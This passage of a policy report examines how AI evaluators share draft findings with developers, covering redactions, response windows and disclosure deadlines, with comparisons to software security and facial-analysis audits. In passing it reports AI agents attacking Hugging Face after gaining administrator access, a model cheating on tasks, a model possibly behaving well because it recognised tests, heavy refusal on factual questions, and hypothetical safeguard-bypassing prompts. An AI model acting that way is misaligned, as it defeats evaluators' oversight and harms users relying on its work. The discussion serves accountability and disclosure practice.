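- how training had produced the behaviour, and how to fix it

A redaction summary can't make up for a narrow scope, because a developer may have removed nothing important from the answers and still have kept the most awkward questions off the list. OpenAI did explain its dates, saying that a model first got administrator access to the relevant system on 26 June and that the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. The report also set out its scope clearly, so a careful reader can see what is missing, though someone who only hears that OpenAI allowed an independent investigation will not.

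The investigators also edited the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. By contrast, METR said it had made no changes to the conclusions or tone of the 2025 review after Anthropic checked it for confidential information. The investigators knew their report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. They said this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but that they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI used their findings in its own report, which the investigators did not see before publication.

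Sharing drafts with OpenAI improved the evidence. The original plan was a single two-day visit. In their first draft, the investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited them back. In the second, they pointed out that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI invited them back again and gave them 1,196 transcripts of agents' work, where previously they had worked with about 285. If they hadn't shared their drafts, they would probably have published conclusions based on the smaller set.

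### Conclusions from evidence the public cannot see

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic, published on 5 November, combined unusually deep access with heavy redaction. The work took eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and held about 15 interviews with employees. But it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

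METR could tell readers about the redactions and say whether any finding depended significantly on redacted information. It based these rights on the approach to transparency it had set out on 14 October.

METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had removed. The table is much more useful than the general statement in the Frontier Risk Report because it gives readers an idea of how much they are missing. But they still can't tell whether they would agree with METR if they saw the rest.

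The published numbers support a range of conclusions. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Its main analysis of benchmark scores gave a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave speedups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

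Someone with only these figures could reasonably estimate 1.4. METR, which had seen much more, estimated about 2 and said it wouldn't be surprised by 1.3 or 3. Outsiders can't tell how much the redacted evidence contributed to that estimate.

METR's judgement matters more here because the redacted evidence was ambiguous, and other experts might interpret it differently if they could see it. METR said that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure about it. Brinsa attributed the headline estimate to "most" of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, so perhaps not all of them shared it.

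In September, Cotra, who had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, argued that readers should not have to trust an evaluator's scientific judgement, even if they have to trust that it isn't lying. She favoured publishing as much evidence as possible so that developers could learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them, outside scientists could take part in debates about safety standards, and the public could tell competent evaluators from overly friendly ones.

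Cotra thought the Hugging Face report came fairly close to this ideal, although METR had not shared its prompts or code. She wrote that a careful reader's interpretation of the report would be about as good as hers. That seems a little generous, because readers got much of the agents' reasoning only in paraphrase. The November report was much further from the ideal because of Anthropic's redactions.

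Cotra's first reason for publishing evidence is that other developers could learn from it, but Anthropic gave that same possibility as its reason for those redactions. Both can be right, because sharing a method for monitoring agents is different from sharing a method for training stronger ones. Evidence about how AI speeds up research is a hard case, because it bears on safety and could also help a competitor. Three weeks before the assessment came out, Anthropic had said it was having evaluators share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about risk, but the public got the conclusions without most of the best evidence.

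METR's May conclusion requires less trust because the outside evidence behind it was largely public, so readers could follow the argument and look for counterexamples. A conclusion based on hidden evidence still has some value, especially when the developer could not have vetoed a more alarming one, as in November.

How much readers should trust METR also depends on its independence. METR takes no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of frontier AI companies, but it accepts free use of the companies' models, which was worth about $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation alone. Money is probably not the main threat to its independence, since it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but access is harder to replace. One reader commented under METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that the evaluator needs the relationship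 more than the company does.

That may be a little less true since Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which they pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. But a company that falls out with METR could presumably keep its pledge by hiring someone else.

METR's staff can't easily fill the gaps in a redacted report later, either, because under METR's confidentiality policy they are not supposed to comment on developers based on non-public information. If an outside expert misreads the November report because of a redaction, the METR researchers who know this can't explain the mistake. They would need Anthropic's permission to release the redacted passage, unless a future agreement let an arbitrator decide.

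## Time to correct errors and reply

A response window gives a developer a fixed time to answer an evaluator's findings before the public reads them. Some windows are meant to let the developer repair a dangerous flaw. Even when there is nothing to repair, the developer can point out mistakes in the findings and prepare a reply before its customers and regulators see the criticism. METR gave four companies a week to read a courtesy draft of its Frontier Risk Report.

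### Facts, evidence and judgements

A developer who objects to a draft may be correcting a fact, supplying evidence the evaluator didn't have, or disputing a judgement. Evaluators should handle these differently, because a developer often knows the facts best but has an interest in favourable judgements.

Simple factual errors are the easiest to correct. Suppose an evaluator writes in a draft that a model completed 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and the developer replies that the version tested was older than the one named in the draft. The evaluator can check its records and fix the sentence. If the fix changes a conclusion, the evaluator should tell readers.

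Grading mistakes are factual errors too, but they take more work to find. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. In one test, OpenAI (2025) asked the models 60 forbidden questions, each in roughly 20 variations, and an automated grader scored whether the model had resisted. One prompt came from a landlord who wanted to hide a dislike of babies, old people and disabled people from prospective tenants. Claude Sonnet 4 refused, which the grader counted as a success. Claude Opus 4 suggested lawful criteria, such as income and rental history, and advised applying them equally to everyone, but the grader counted this as a failure. After reading many such cases, OpenAI's staff concluded that grading errors explained most of the apparent gap between the Claude models and OpenAI's own reasoning models.

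OpenAI caught this problem itself. A developer reading a draft would probably look for wrongly graded failures too, because each one makes its model look worse, but it would need the transcripts to find them. Canada's innovation department, ISED, accepts in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that developers may need more detailed findings than the public does. It also warns that developers can train later models on released test questions, which makes the test useless. An evaluator could share only the transcripts of the failures.

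New evidence is harder to handle because the evaluator may be unable to check it. The Hugging Face investigation avoided this problem because OpenAI answered the drafts with transcripts that the investigators could read. But a developer might reply that a safeguard the evaluator never saw would have stopped the attack. Unless the evaluator can test that safeguard, it should keep its finding unchanged and print the reply as the developer's claim. It could do the same with evidence that arrives a day before publication, and update the report later if the evidence proves sound. Otherwise a developer could delay a report indefinitely by sending a little more evidence each time.

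A developer may also fix a problem after reading about it in the draft. That doesn't make the draft wrong, so the evaluator should report both the problem and the fix. METR did roughly this with the two versions of its May review, although readers then had two documents to compare.

A developer and an evaluator may agree on the results but disagree about how to judge them. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its tests of factual accuracy, and wrote that this limited their usefulness. Anthropic could fairly have replied that a model should admit when it doesn't know an answer. OpenAI considered a refusal better than a wrong answer, and on one of the tests the Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones as OpenAI's o3. An evaluator should consider an objection like this, since its wording may be too strong, but it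 shouldn't have to change its view.

Some disputes that look like matters of opinion have a correct answer. ISED gives the example of two models that score 83 and 87 on the same 100 questions. The 95% confidence interval for the first score runs from 74% to 89%, so the difference may be due to chance. If a draft called the first model worse, its developer would be right to object and the evaluator should change the sentence.

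An evaluator can print a developer's reply without agreeing with it, and the best place is next to the finding. Readers then see the objection while they are judging the finding, whereas a reply on the company's blog may reach different people at a different time. A reply that has to answer a specific sentence is also harder to fill with general reassurance. The evaluator would also have less reason to soften its wording if the developer could object in the same document.

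A developer's reply may make a well-supported finding look like one side of an argument, especially if the press team writes it. Limiting the reply's length and letting the evaluator answer briefly would both help.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index handles disputes

The best-documented example of developers contesting draft findings is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. It doesn't test whether models are dangerous, but an evaluator that does could handle developers' responses in much the same way. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators worth one point each, such as whether the company discloses how much computation it used in the final training run and whether it names the outside bodies that evaluated the model before release.

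Seven companies had four weeks to write their own reports on these indicators, with up to two more weeks on request. The index team used public information to write reports on the other six, including Anthropic and xAI. Two team members then independently scored every indicator. They agreed 89.4% of the time and discussed the remaining 138 cases until they reached consensus.

All 13 companies received a draft with a score and a justification for each indicator, even if they hadn't written a report. They had one week to give a first response. Many then exchanged long emails with the team or arranged video calls. The whole response stage ran from August into September 2025. The team later sent each company its final report to validate, and shared the release materials a few days before publication as a courtesy.

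Earlier editions worked similarly. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) gathered public information on ten companies and sent them their scores so they could rebut them. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the companies supplied the information themselves, and in April 2024 they could contest scores on specific indicators, if necessary by disclosing new information.

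In the 2025 edition, companies clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on an average of 18.9 indicators (the median was 21). The response stage raised the average score by 9.71 points, from about 31 to about 41. AI21 Labs gained the most, rising from 47 to 66.

Wan and colleagues report these changes as totals, so it is hard to tell how many corrected the team's mistakes. A company can also gain a point by publishing something it had kept private, even if the draft was correct when written. This was common in the 2024 edition, when companies published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Such disclosures serve the index's stated aim of getting developers to disclose more, but they mean that a 10-point rise does not show that the draft score was wrong by 10 points. The team also made a few changes to keep its scoring consistent between companies.

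Some of the changes were probably corrections, though, because the team sometimes missed public information. It had an AI agent search for such information on the six companies that hadn't written reports. For each company, on an average of 13 of the 100 indicators, the agent found relevant information that the team had overlooked, and on an average of 8 it missed information that the team had found. The team added the agent's discoveries before scoring. Experienced researchers had missed that much, so a company's own staff could probably point out more.

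Developers have little reason to report errors in their own favour. Suppose a draft wrongly denies a company 10 points and wrongly awards it 10 others. The company's total is correct, but if it contests only the first error, its final score will be 10 points too high. This is less of a problem for the index because the team's usual mistake was failing to find information, and correcting that should raise scores.

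An evaluator with a poor set-up can easily miss a dangerous ability that a model has, and the developer may not know about the error or may not mention it. The evaluator therefore needs someone else to look for mistakes that make the model look safer than it is, such as a second evaluator who reads the draft at the same time as the developer.

A response stage may also favour companies with spare staff. Wan and colleagues found that companies that wrote their own reports and engaged more with the team scored considerably higher, which they attribute partly to effort. More open companies may simply be more willing to engage, but one company declined to take part because its team was too busy.

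Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) collects the final reports, so readers can look up a company's disclosures without relying on its press office or the index team's summary. An evaluator that copied this procedure could also print the draft and final scores side by side and note whether each change corrected a mistake or reflected new information.

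### What Anthropic and OpenAI saw before publication

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic simultaneously published the results of their tests of each other's models, according to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025). The models were already public, but both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around them to allow the tests.

OpenAI almost certainly read Anthropic's findings before publication, because its report discusses what it had learned from them and names some of the more unusual subjects Anthropic had tested, such as spirituality and bizarre behaviour. It is less clear whether Anthropic read OpenAI's findings, how long either company had for review, and whether either asked for changes.

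The discussion in OpenAI's report also works as a published reply. Anthropic had found that o3 behaved most robustly, but that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including by giving detailed instructions for making drugs. OpenAI didn't dispute these findings. It agreed that its models had room for improvement, wrote that Anthropic's concerns generally matched its own research priorities, and pointed to significant improvements on misuse in GPT-5.

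OpenAI had launched GPT-5 earlier that month, after the tests. This was useful for ChatGPT users to know, since the tested models had powered ChatGPT at the time. But the exchange didn't cover GPT-5, so readers who had Anthropic's evidence about the old models had to rely mostly on OpenAI's claims about the new one. An evaluator that gets a reply like this could ask for time to test the new model, or at least point out that it hasn't tested it.

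OpenAI linked to Anthropic's report and recommended reading both, which is fairly close to printing the reply beside the finding. A reader who opened only Anthropic's report would still have had to find OpenAI's reply separately.

The two companies knew they were about to publish findings about each other's models, which probably made them more careful and may also have made them more polite. OpenAI advised readers not to draw sweeping conclusions from its tests, which was sensible because it had designed many of them around weaknesses in its own models. Outsiders can't tell whether either company also left out harsher criticism. An independent evaluator wouldn't face this pressure, because it has no models for a developer to criticise.

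### How long a developer needs

The right length depends on what the developer has to check. Take the draft that reports 40 successes in 100 hacking tasks. If it takes half an hour to read each successful attempt, reading all 40 takes 20 hours, or about half a week for one person. These are rough guesses for a report of that size:

| Window | What the developer could check | What it would probably have to leave |
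|---|---|---|
| A day | Names, dates, model versions, sums and confidential details | Whether the grader was right |
| A week | Transcripts of the worst results, its own records, a quick rerun | Whether a different set-up would change the result |
| A month | Results from a new set-up, or a second opinion from outside | Questions that need a new kind of test |

About a week seems right for most reports, and the Transparency Index allows the same for a first response to 100 separate scores. A day is only long enough to correct obvious slips, particularly if the only person who knows the answer is away. A developer would catch more errors in a month, but would spend most of the extra time on work it could publish later as separate research.

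The index sets a deadline for the first response and then continues the discussion, a practice worth copying. A developer can usually list its objections within a week, even if it can't settle them all. The evaluator can then allow more time for a specific problem, such as a disputed transcript, and refuse it for a general complaint that the report is unfair.

Long windows also give a developer time to do things unrelated to accuracy. It can brief journalists, prepare a campaign, or release a new version so that the finding looks out of date when it appears. It can also publish its own, milder account first, and people who have read that may pay less attention to the full one. The Hugging Face investigators, for instance, didn't see OpenAI's own report in advance. Evaluators could reasonably ask to see a developer's reply before it comes out, and to publish early if the developer goes first.

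A slow process also makes the findings out of date. The 2025 index scored each company on its flagship model as of May and came out in December. It assessed OpenAI on o3, but by December GPT-5 had been out for four months. Scoring and writing took most of that time, so a shorter response stage would have helped only a little. An index of company habits is probably still useful after such a delay, but a report on how well a particular model hacks would lose much of its value.

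Evaluators who work without a developer's help don't have to give any notice, and they may not know whom to notify. At an October 2024 workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind contrasted AI with penetration testing, where specialists who break into computer systems to find weaknesses have rules about whom to tell and when. When he found flaws in AI models, he more or less wrote a paper and put it online, and he wished for better norms. When other companies build on a model, its flaws affect them too, so it isn't obvious whom to tell first.

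Some evaluators may also have good reason not to show developers their findings before publication. Deb Raji, an AI auditor and researcher at Mozilla, told the same workshop that auditors lack protection against retaliation. A hostile developer given a week's warning could close the evaluator's account or send a lawyer's letter before anything was public.

Publishing without notice avoids this, but any mistake the developer could have caught goes out with the report, and a later correction may not reach everyone who read the original. The risk is more acceptable when the evaluator used a public model and others can repeat the test. The evaluator could also ask an outside expert to read the draft, though an outsider won't know what is in the developer's logs.

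### When the launch date sets the clock

Before a launch, testing and the developer's response have to share the same limited time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, argue that evaluators with one to three weeks can often find only obvious vulnerabilities. They can try basic prompts and run existing benchmarks, but they usually have no time to design new tests, adapt old ones or rerun those that failed, so they may underestimate what a model can do. The paper cites METR and the UK AI Security Institute on these limits.

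The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Developers have often given evaluators much less. According to Charnock and colleagues, outside evaluators had a week at most with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Apollo Research and the UK institute had less than a week with Sonnet 4.5. The model showed low rates of deception in testing, but Apollo was concerned that it might have behaved well because it recognised the tests, and finding out would probably have taken more than a few days.

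More recent practice is a little better, but METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, half the code's figure. Evaluators can also lose time if the developer hasn't told them which version is final, as happened with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

Late access leaves less time for testing, writing the report and getting the developer's response. Suppose a developer gives access 30 days before launch and wants the report published on launch day. Twenty business days of testing take four weeks, which leaves two days for both the writing and the response. If the evaluator needs a week to write and the developer needs a week to respond, only 16 days remain for testing, or about 12 business days. If access also comes a week late, about seven business days remain.

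The developer controls both the start of access and the launch date, so it can't fairly complain that it had too little time to respond. The evaluator can't move the launch, so in practice it usually has to test less, write faster, or skip the developer review that might have caught its mistakes.

Longer testing takes up the developer's staff time and may delay a release. The model may also change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator tests a version the public never gets. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers can partly make up for a shorter testing period by giving evaluators deeper access. For example, evaluators get more precise results from fewer runs if they can see the probability the model assigned to each possible next word. Extra documents help less because evaluators need time to read them.

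Another option is for the evaluator to publish a short summary on launch day, marked as preliminary, and the full report after the developer has had proper time to respond. The full report would come too late to affect the decision to release, and fewer people would probably read it. But it would contain fewer mistakes than a rushed one, and the developer could still act on it by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model.

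Whichever option they choose, evaluators should state when they got access, when they received the final version, and how long the developer had to comment. Readers could then tell whether a reassuring result came from four weeks of testing or four days.

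## Time to fix a flaw before it is made public

A week is usually enough to check a draft for errors, but it may not be enough to fix a dangerous flaw. Suppose an evaluator finds a prompt that gets a public model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Publishing the prompt at once would help anyone who wanted to misuse it, but an evaluator that waited for a fix might never publish. Security researchers have faced this problem with ordinary software for decades. Many use coordinated disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately and publish it after a set time.

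### Deadlines in software security

The finder first sends the vendor (the company or open-source project responsible for the software) a private report with enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The vendor acknowledges the report, checks it and works on a fix. When the deadline comes, the finder publishes, usually even if the vendor hasn't finished.

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) passes finders' reports of security flaws to vendors and publishes notes on the flaws. Under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, CERT/CC publishes 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch exists. It may publish sooner if attackers are already using the flaw, or later if the fix means changing a technical standard, and it doesn't publish everything it receives. CERT/CC generally counts the 45 days from its first attempt to contact the vendor, so a vendor can't delay publication by not replying.

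CERT/CC separates the time for commenting on a draft from the time for fixing the flaw. According to its *An Overview of the Coordination Process*, the vendor and the finder typically see a draft one to two weeks before publication. CERT/CC posts the vendor's statement even if the vendor disagrees with CERT/CC's assessment, but makes the final decision about what appears on its site.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives vendors 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. For more than ten years before that, Google's researchers had let vendors choose the publication date. Project Zero (2019) explained that many fixes then took over six months, and that vendors never fixed some of the flaws. Under the deadline, one vendor responded 40% faster than before. By July 2025, the team had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch. Vendors may have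 been getting better at security anyway, but the difference from the earlier decade is large.

In July 2025, Project Zero announced a trial of early public notices (Willis, 2025). Within about a week of reporting a flaw, it would name the vendor and product and give the dates of the report and the deadline, but withhold the technical details. The main aim was to warn companies that build on the vendor's software that they would soon have a fix to pass on. The notices also show which fixes are overdue. On 3 November 2026, Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed six flaws that had passed their deadline without a fix, five of them in Google's own Android and Pixel products.

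These deadlines are about to get much shorter, because AI models help attackers find the same flaws and work out from a patch how to attack devices that don't have it yet. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced on 13 November that Project Zero would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, with few exceptions, and would no longer allow up to 30 extra days for users to install a patch. Three days later, in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines*, Anthropic (2026) announced shorter deadlines for flaws it finds in other people's software.

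| Who publishes | Deadline in December 2026 | Later deadline |
|---|---|---|
| CERT/CC | 45 days | – |
| Project Zero | 90 days | 60 days from 2 February 2027, then 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic, for flaws in others' software | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest |

A fixed deadline lets the finder of a flaw publish without the vendor's consent. Under OpenAI's supplier terms, OpenAI could block a report by not answering, whereas a vendor that ignores Project Zero only loses time to prepare. If the vendor says it won't fix the flaw, Project Zero still publishes the details, along with its own assessment of the vendor's response.

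The early notice also makes it harder to drop an assessment quietly. If an AI evaluator announced every assessment within a week of starting it, and gave a publication date, outsiders would know to ask about a report that never appeared.

A deadline works only if the finder enforces it. Project Zero has been strict, extending its deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases. Anthropic has been less strict. In November it said some of its high- and critical-severity reports were more than 90 days old and still unpublished, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days.

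The finder also has to be free to publish. Project Zero can study most software without asking the vendor, but an evaluator of a pre-release model would need the deadline written into its contract.

### Gender Shades and the companies it named

Some of the best evidence on what happens when auditors warn AI companies before publishing comes from face-analysis software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, could tell men from women in photographs.

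The two existing photo collections they checked were about 80% and 86% lighter-skinned, so they built their own. It contained official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale that the researchers then split into lighter and darker. They ran the tests in April and May 2017 and found these error rates:

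| Group | Microsoft | Face++ | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darker-skinned women | 20.8% | 34.5% | 34.7% |
| Darker-skinned men | 6.0% | 0.7% | 12.0% |
| Lighter-skinned women | 1.7% | 6.0% | 7.1% |
| Lighter-skinned men | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Everyone | 6.3% | 10.0% | 12.1% |

A customer who saw only the 6.3% overall error rate of Microsoft's product would not have guessed that it misclassified about one in five darker-skinned women. Poorer photographs from the African parliaments might have explained the higher error rate, so Buolamwini and Gebru also looked at South Africa alone, where the photographs were about as sharp as the European ones. There, Microsoft's product made no mistakes on men or lighter-skinned women but misclassified 23.8% of darker-skinned women.

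The auditors had the same access as any software developer who used these products, so the companies had no contractual veto. The auditors still gave the three companies notice by sending them the paper, with company names removed, on 19 December 2017. A *New York Times* article made the results and the names public 52 days later, on 9 February 2018.

None of the companies had released an improved version by then. IBM released one 66 days after the notice, Microsoft after 189 days and Face++ after 190. Only IBM would have met a 90-day deadline. If the auditors had waited for all three, the public would have learned of the problem more than four months later than it did, and the companies would probably have felt less pressure to fix it.

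Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018. They added two companies that the first audit had not covered, Amazon and the much smaller Kairos. The gap between each product's best and worst group, in percentage points, was:

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4 |
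| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5 |

All three audited companies improved a lot, while the two unaudited companies had gaps similar to those the audited companies started with. This suggests that the audit worked. Microsoft and IBM also mentioned the audit when they announced their new versions, which is fairly strong evidence that it influenced them.

The comparison can't prove that the audit caused the whole improvement. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have improved just as fast from a worse start. The study covered only five companies, and the researchers hadn't assigned them to the two groups at random. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the private notice from the effects of press coverage and competition between the named companies.

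The improvement may also not have extended to other faces or other tasks. The researchers did not share their photographs between the two tests, but their paper contained enough information for a company to rebuild the collection, and IBM tested its new version on a replica. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology later studied 189 algorithms, including ones that check whether two photos show the same person. On that task, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

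### Amazon's objections

Amazon disputed the 2019 results in AWS's *Thoughts on Recent Research Paper and Associated Article on Amazon Rekognition*. Matt Wood, who managed AI at Amazon's cloud business, called the paper misleading. He said the researchers had used an outdated version of Rekognition and had not said how confident the software had to be before they counted its answer. He also argued that guessing a person's gender is facial analysis, which uses different technology from facial recognition, where software matches a face to an identity. Amazon's own test of more than 12,000 photos, divided equally among six ethnic groups, had found no significant difference in accuracy.

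The complaint about the version of Rekognition tested was reasonable. Amazon updated the software in November 2018, between the August test and the paper's publication in January, and a rerun would have shown whether the update helped. The confidence threshold can also affect the measured error rate. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women when it counted only answers above 99% confidence, while the researchers counted every answer and got 16.97%.

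Customers don't always use a threshold, though. Amazon recommended a 99% threshold to police using facial recognition, but a sheriff's office in Washington County said it did not set one, according to Biometric Update's *Buolamwini responds to Amazon as police admit facial recognition recommendations not followed*.

Amazon's own test is less convincing. It grouped people by ethnicity, but Buolamwini and Gebru had used skin type because skin tone varies so much within ethnic groups. Amazon also published no error rates for its six groups, so readers could not check what it meant by "no significant difference".

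Amazon was right that an error rate for gender classification is a poor guide to how often software will match a face to the wrong person. The technology policy think tank ITIF also called the study misleading in its *Note to Press* (2019), although it accepted that some systems were less accurate on darker and female faces. But the study reported results for gender classification, and the distinction doesn't make those results wrong. Buolamwini replied that every system that analyses faces needs checking for harmful bias, and that people can abuse even an accurate one. She later told a US House committee, in *Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini* (2019), that lawmakers should regulate all facial analysis tasks, not only recognition.

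In March 2019, two months before that testimony, around 45 AI researchers signed an open letter urging Amazon to stop selling Rekognition to police, according to Computerworld's *Google, Facebook, Microsoft AI experts slam Amazon’s Rekognition*. Amazon said the researchers had not taken up its offers to discuss the results. If the two sides had agreed on the version and the threshold before publication, they could have argued about the more important question of what the results meant for police use.

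### What is different about AI models

A software vendor can often correct a few lines of code and show that an attack no longer works. The developer of an AI model may have to retrain it or add a filter, and neither is certain to work. If a dangerous prompt succeeded in 40 of 100 attempts before the change and 4 of 100 after, people could reasonably disagree about whether the developer had fixed the flaw.

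Project Zero's new rule largely avoids this argument. Silvanovich wrote that the team would still track whether vendors had fixed their flaws, but would publish on the same day whether or not they had. AI evaluators could do the same and report the success rate before and after any fix.

Shorter deadlines carry more risk when nobody knows how to fix the flaw. From January, Anthropic will give vendors less time for the most serious flaws, which makes sense if vendors can write a patch quickly. It would make less sense for the nerve agent prompt if the developer had tried several remedies without success. The evaluator could then publish on time that the flaw exists and how often the prompt works, but keep the prompt itself private.

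A developer can also suppress the examples in a report without removing their cause. Suppose an evaluator has 100 prompts that get around a model's safeguards. It sends 20 to the developer and keeps 80. A month later the model refuses all 20, but 60 of the 80 still work. The developer has probably taught the model to recognise the examples, and most of the weakness remains. If the evaluator had sent all 100, it would have had to write new prompts to discover this. Holding some back makes the flaw harder to fix, since the developer has fewer examples to learn from, but the evaluator can send more if the developer shows that it needs them.

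One flaw may affect many developers, because they train similar models on similar data. An evaluator that tells only one developer leaves the others' users exposed, but if it tells them all, somebody may leak the details. Project Zero generally refuses to share its reports with third parties, partly because it has seen such sharing raise the risk of leaks and slow patches. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers need a process for telling each other about significant risks and how to reduce them. Giving every developer the same deadline would at least stop the slowest one from holding up publication, although no developer can update already downloaded copies of an open model.

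Many findings about AI models describe a tendency rather than a specific attack that should be kept secret. Publishing METR's finding that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on its tasks, for example, gave attackers very little and gave customers a reason to check the model's work more carefully. A finding like this doesn't need a repair window beyond the week for comments, even if the developer would like time to train the tendency away first. The length of any further delay should depend on how much the details would help someone do harm, not on how embarrassing they are.

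### Where to report a flaw

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI model may not know where to send it or what will happen next. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, made three proposals:

- Researchers should use a standard form for reporting flaws and follow agreed rules while testing, so that developers can reproduce and sort reports more easily.
- Developers should run reporting programmes that cover a broad range of flaws, with legal protection for researchers.
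- The field should build shared infrastructure to pass each report to everyone the flaw may affect.

The third proposal would do for AI roughly what CERT/CC does for software, and it looks like the best way to handle flaws that affect several developers. The first two would make flaws easier to report, but they would not protect the public much if a developer could still decide when the report came out.

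Anthropic's arrangements depend on who found the flaw. Its November deadlines apply to flaws it finds in other people's software. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* does not generally cover flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic. The company has a separate *Responsible Disclosure Policy* for those, in which it promises to evaluate reports promptly.

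Anthropic has also moved its vulnerability reporting to a bug bounty programme, which rewards people who find flaws. In a version of the programme's terms, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to publish, but asks them not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they have its written confirmation. On its face, this lets Anthropic control the timing, as vendors did before Project Zero introduced deadlines. Anthropic has good reasons to want some delay, but it could give outsiders the same 30 or 45 days that it will soon give other companies.

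### Ninety days and the life of a model

Developers release new models so often that a long wait before publication can outlast the period when a finding is most useful. Auditors can publish a finding before the next model comes out only if the time they take to find and report the flaw, plus the wait, is shorter than the gap between releases.

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026 and the one for Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, 48 days later. Suppose an evaluator found a flaw in Opus 5.5 and reported it either on launch day or after ten business days of testing, on 6 October. The finding would become public on these dates:

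| Window | Reported 22 September | Reported 6 October |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 29 September | 13 October |
| 30 days | 22 October | 5 November |
| 45 days | 6 November | 20 November |
| 60 days | 21 November | 5 December |
| 90 days | 21 December | 4 January 2027 |

With a 90-day window, even a flaw reported on launch day would become public 42 days after the newer model's release on 9 November. If the evaluator tested for ten business days before reporting the flaw, a 30-day window would end only four days before that release, and a 45-day window would end after it. To publish by 9 November under a 90-day window, the evaluator would have had to report the flaw on 11 August, six weeks before launch. That would have required pre-release access, which often comes with limits on publication.

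Mythos 5.2 didn't directly replace Opus 5.5, so some customers would probably still have been using Opus 5.5 when the finding came out. The two latest Mythos models, 5.1 and 5.2, are a closer comparison. METR's summaries of its work on them came out at most ten weeks apart, and 90 days is almost thirteen weeks, so a flaw reported when Mythos 5.1 launched would probably have become public after Mythos 5.2 was out.

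A finding published after the tested model has been replaced can still matter, because the new model may have the same flaw. But readers can't tell whether it does, and the developer can say that the report describes an old product, as Amazon did. The evaluator could avoid this by repeating the test on the newest public model in the last week of the window and publishing both results.

For flaws that need a long window, an early notice like Project Zero's would let users of Opus 5.5 know by 29 September that a report was coming. Willis argued that such a notice doesn't help attackers because it leaves out the technical details. That is less true of AI models, since anyone with an account can try hundreds of prompts, and people who knew that a model had a weakness on nerve agents would know where to start. An evaluator could name the model and the publication date but leave out the subject.

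## What happened in other fields when the examined party saw the draft

There is very little direct evidence on how a developer's review changes AI evaluation reports, because outsiders rarely see the drafts or the contracts. Other fields have more experience. Drug companies often read clinical trial results before the public does, US government agencies read drafts of audits about them, and borrowers hear about their credit ratings in advance. Researchers have studied how much control the drug companies get, but for audits and ratings the best evidence is the rules.

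### Clinical trials

A drug company that sponsors a trial typically contracts doctors at universities and hospitals, called investigators, to recruit and treat the patients. An ethics committee must first approve the trial's plan, called the protocol. Many protocols also state who may publish the results, so researchers can compare the sponsor's rights with what readers could learn about them from the published paper.

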